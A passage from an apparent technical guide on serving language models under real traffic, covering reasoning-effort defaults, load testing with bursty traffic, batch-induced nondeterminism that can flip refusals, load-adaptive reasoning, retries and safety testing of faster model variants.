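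Programmers may accept longer waits than a company expects. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding agent, Claude Code, from high to medium because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly less intelligence and much lower latency on most tasks. Users complained that the agent had become less capable, and after about a month Anthropic reversed the change, calling it "the wrong tradeoff" (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). Most users had kept the medium default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Fortune (2026) reported that some paying users of related products couldn't change the default. A team should therefore choose the default as carefully as if users couldn't change it.

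An overnight job can use methods that are too slow for chat. The earlier example of a million 500-token replies in eight hours would take six of the shop's machines, each generating 128 replies at once, and cost about $670 in rent, not counting the time to read the prompts. Best-of-8 would take 48 machines and cost about $5,400. A sensible compromise is to give more samples to the prompts likely to gain most, as AdaBoN does. With an average of four replies per prompt, that takes 24 machines and costs about $2,700. A classifier can then read every finished reply, and the model can reason for 1,000 tokens before rewriting each one the classifier rejects. If the classifier rejects 2%, the rewrites add only 1.5% to the tokens generated.

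### Realistic test traffic

These estimates assume that requests arrive at a steady rate and that replies are all the same length, but real traffic varies in both. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li et al., 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud service. Requests often arrived in bursts, and a few customers caused most of the bursts. For one small model, 29 of 2,412 customers sent 90% of the requests. Average prompt and reply lengths also changed during the day, by up to 63% and 46% respectively, and they didn't rise and fall together.

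Many load tests draw arrival times and request lengths separately from overall averages, so they miss the bursts of similar requests that a single large customer sends. Xiang and colleagues compared this method with ServeGen, which generates traffic customer by customer, by using each to estimate how many servers a real ten-minute period of 30,000 requests would need. With 99th-percentile limits of 2.25 seconds to the first token and 0.5 seconds between tokens, the real traffic needed 24 servers. The estimate was 12 with the simpler method and 25 with ServeGen.

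Reply lengths matter as much as arrivals. For most of the non-reasoning models, lengths closely followed an exponential distribution, with many short replies and a few very long ones. If the shop's replies followed this pattern and averaged 300 tokens, about 20% would be longer than 476 tokens and miss the 10-second limit at normal speed, even without any delay from an alignment method. The longest of four candidates would average 625 tokens, compared with 403 under the bell curve assumed earlier. The shop should measure its own reply lengths first, then cap long replies or set a looser completion limit for them.

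*FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.48 billion requests to a marketplace of many models, found that the busiest 5% of seconds carried between about 9.5% and 18% of an hour's requests. If the shop averages two requests per second, its busiest seconds could bring about four to seven, and its machine can handle 4.9. Ten seconds at the top of that range, 7.2 requests per second, would leave 23 requests waiting. The last would wait almost five seconds to start, but the shop's budget allows only half a second for the queue.

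Zhang and colleagues saw no pronounced daily cycle in the number of requests, which they attribute to the platform's global customers, while Alibaba's traffic peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning. A shop with customers in one country should expect something closer to Alibaba's pattern. Both teams have released tools that generate test traffic, which help a company that hasn't launched yet, but after launch its own records are a better basis for testing.

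### Running the load test

The shop can record when each request arrives and how long the prompt and reply are without keeping any customer's text. It then sends requests at the recorded times, using filler text of the same length, and mixes in a fixed set of test prompts whose replies it will grade. It should run the test at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the expected peak request rate. At four requests per second, an hour of testing gives 14,400 requests, of which 144 fall beyond the 99th percentile.

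Two mistakes in the replay can spoil the result. The first is to use a test program that waits for each reply before sending the next request. Such a program slows down whenever the server does, so a queue never builds up. The program should send requests at the recorded times, however slow the replies are. The second mistake is to double the load by halving every gap between requests. In Alibaba's data for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, gaps between turns of a conversation clustered around 100 seconds, because people need time to read and type. When Xiang and colleagues shortened those gaps to scale up the multi-turn traffic, they created bursts that real users wouldn't cause. To double the load, the test should start twice as many conversations and keep the gaps within each one unchanged.

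For each load level, the team should report the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of the time to first visible text and of the total time, along with the share of requests that meet every limit. One percentile isn't enough, because a system that is faster at one percentile can be slower at another. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) compares two serving programs on a summarisation task, where Sarathi-Serve was faster than vLLM at the 99th percentile but slower around the 90th.

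The team should grade the replies from the same run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300 graded replies at each load level. Using the same prompts at every level also lets the team see which replies changed. The results should include the share of replies that the server released before a late check finished.

### Small changes that come from batching

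Even with all settings fixed, a model's replies can change with the load. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. GPU software often adds numbers in a different order when the batch size changes with the load, and the tiny difference that results can change which token the model picks.

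In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token, and produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Software that always adds numbers in the same order made all 1,000 replies identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, this software increased the time for 1,000 short replies from 26 seconds to 42.

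Batching can occasionally turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared small models' replies at different batch sizes. Automatic scoring suggested that 0.51% of safety results changed, compared with 0.14% of results on ordinary questions. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. A larger study of 15 models found that safety did not generally change more than ability, and that more replies switched to refusing than to complying. The rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the models whose wording changed most with batch size also changed most in their refusals.

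Same-order software also helps find the cause of a change. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases, 22 changed with the standard software and none with the same-order version. A team that sees refusals change under load can run the same comparison before it looks for other causes. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals at the batch size the product uses, but only after testing quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits. Quantization had much larger effects in related studies.

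### Mistakes and the logs that reveal them

Tests on an idle server can be misleading. In the table of methods, best-of-4 adds 0.2 seconds on an idle server and 7.2 seconds with 32 requests in progress. Published results often have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues, whose system chooses a sampling method for each maths problem, measured latency for one problem at a time on a single GPU. A team that relies on such figures may choose a method that passes its tests but exceeds the time limit whenever the server is busy. The server should log the queue time, the number of replies in progress and the time per token for each request, so that the team can find the cause of a delay. If the time per token rises with the number of replies in progress, the method needs more machines or fewer candidates.

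A larger change in behaviour occurs when software cuts the number of candidates or the reasoning effort at busy times. In Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LASER*, a reasoning model stops thinking once its confidence in a trial answer passes a threshold, and the threshold falls as the number of active requests L rises:

threshold = 0.95 − 0.04 × tanh((L − 10)/10)

The function tanh runs from −1 to 1, so the threshold changes smoothly and by at most 0.04. The system uses a smoothed value of L here so that it doesn't react to every brief spike. When more than ten requests are active, it also multiplies the maximum number of reasoning steps by 10/L. With 20 active requests, the threshold falls to 0.92 and a ten-step maximum becomes five.

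This method cut average latency by 17–38% compared with fixed thresholds, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point on average. Tang and colleagues simulated the queue and tested two small models on maths and science questions, so their results don't show how the method affects refusals or policy checks. The method also couldn't make up for a shortage of hardware. At the heaviest load, eight requests arrived per second and the server completed about one every three seconds. With the smaller model, only 13.6% of requests met the 30-second deadline.

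Under such a rule, the shop's assistant might check for proof of identity at night but skip the check on a busy afternoon. Suppose it mishandles 2% of address changes with full reasoning and 6% with less, and 30% of requests arrive at busy times. The true failure rate is 3.2%, but a test on a quiet server would show 2%. An attacker could also wait for a busy hour or cause one. The rule of Jacobson and colleagues, which draws fewer extra candidates when the first batch is slow, has a similar effect. They assume that only a small share of the server's traffic uses the rule. If most requests did, each cut in candidates would reduce the load that caused it, and the number of candidates could swing up and down.

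The server should log how many candidates and reasoning tokens it used and why reasoning stopped. The team should compare failure rates between quiet and busy hours. The shop could let the software drop the extra candidates that improve tone but set a minimum amount of reasoning for refunds and addresses. If the server can't provide that minimum, it should queue the request or hand it to a person.

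Model quality can vary with traffic even when a company never lowers it deliberately. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says the company never reduces model quality because of demand or server load. But in August 2025, a bug was sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts, and a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Another bug appeared only at certain batch sizes. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Logging which group of servers handled each request makes this kind of fault easier to find, because the failures cluster in one group.

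Retries can turn a short slowdown into a long one. Suppose the shop receives four requests per second and its machine can handle 4.9. If 40% of requests time out and the customer's app sends each of those once more, the load rises to 5.6 per second. The queue then grows, more requests time out, and the overload can continue after its original cause ends. Retries at several levels multiply. If the app makes up to three attempts and the gateway makes up to three for each of those, one message can cause nine requests to the model, which means generating 36 replies with best-of-4.

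The team should log all attempts at one message under the same identifier so that it can count attempts per message. A rise in that number while the number of distinct messages stays flat suggests retries. The server should also record replies it finished after the customer disconnected, since those waste capacity. The usual remedies are to cancel abandoned requests, wait a random and increasing time before each retry, and limit retries to a small share of traffic, such as 10%.

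The last mistake is to release a fast version of a model based on safety tests of the slow one. GPT-5.5 Instant failed OpenAI's fixed self-harm conversations about three times as often as Thinking did, so a company that tested only Thinking would underestimate the risk of releasing Instant. Earlier tests can also mislead a team that shortens the reasoning, quantizes the weights or edits the prompt to save time. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt that limited the length of replies. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after adding it. For any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, it now plans a longer trial, wider tests and a gradual release.

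The log entry for each reply should record the model version, numerical precision, reasoning setting, prompt version and active checks, and each safety report should list the same details. Software can then raise an alarm when the server uses a combination that no safety report covers, including any fallback used only at peak hours.
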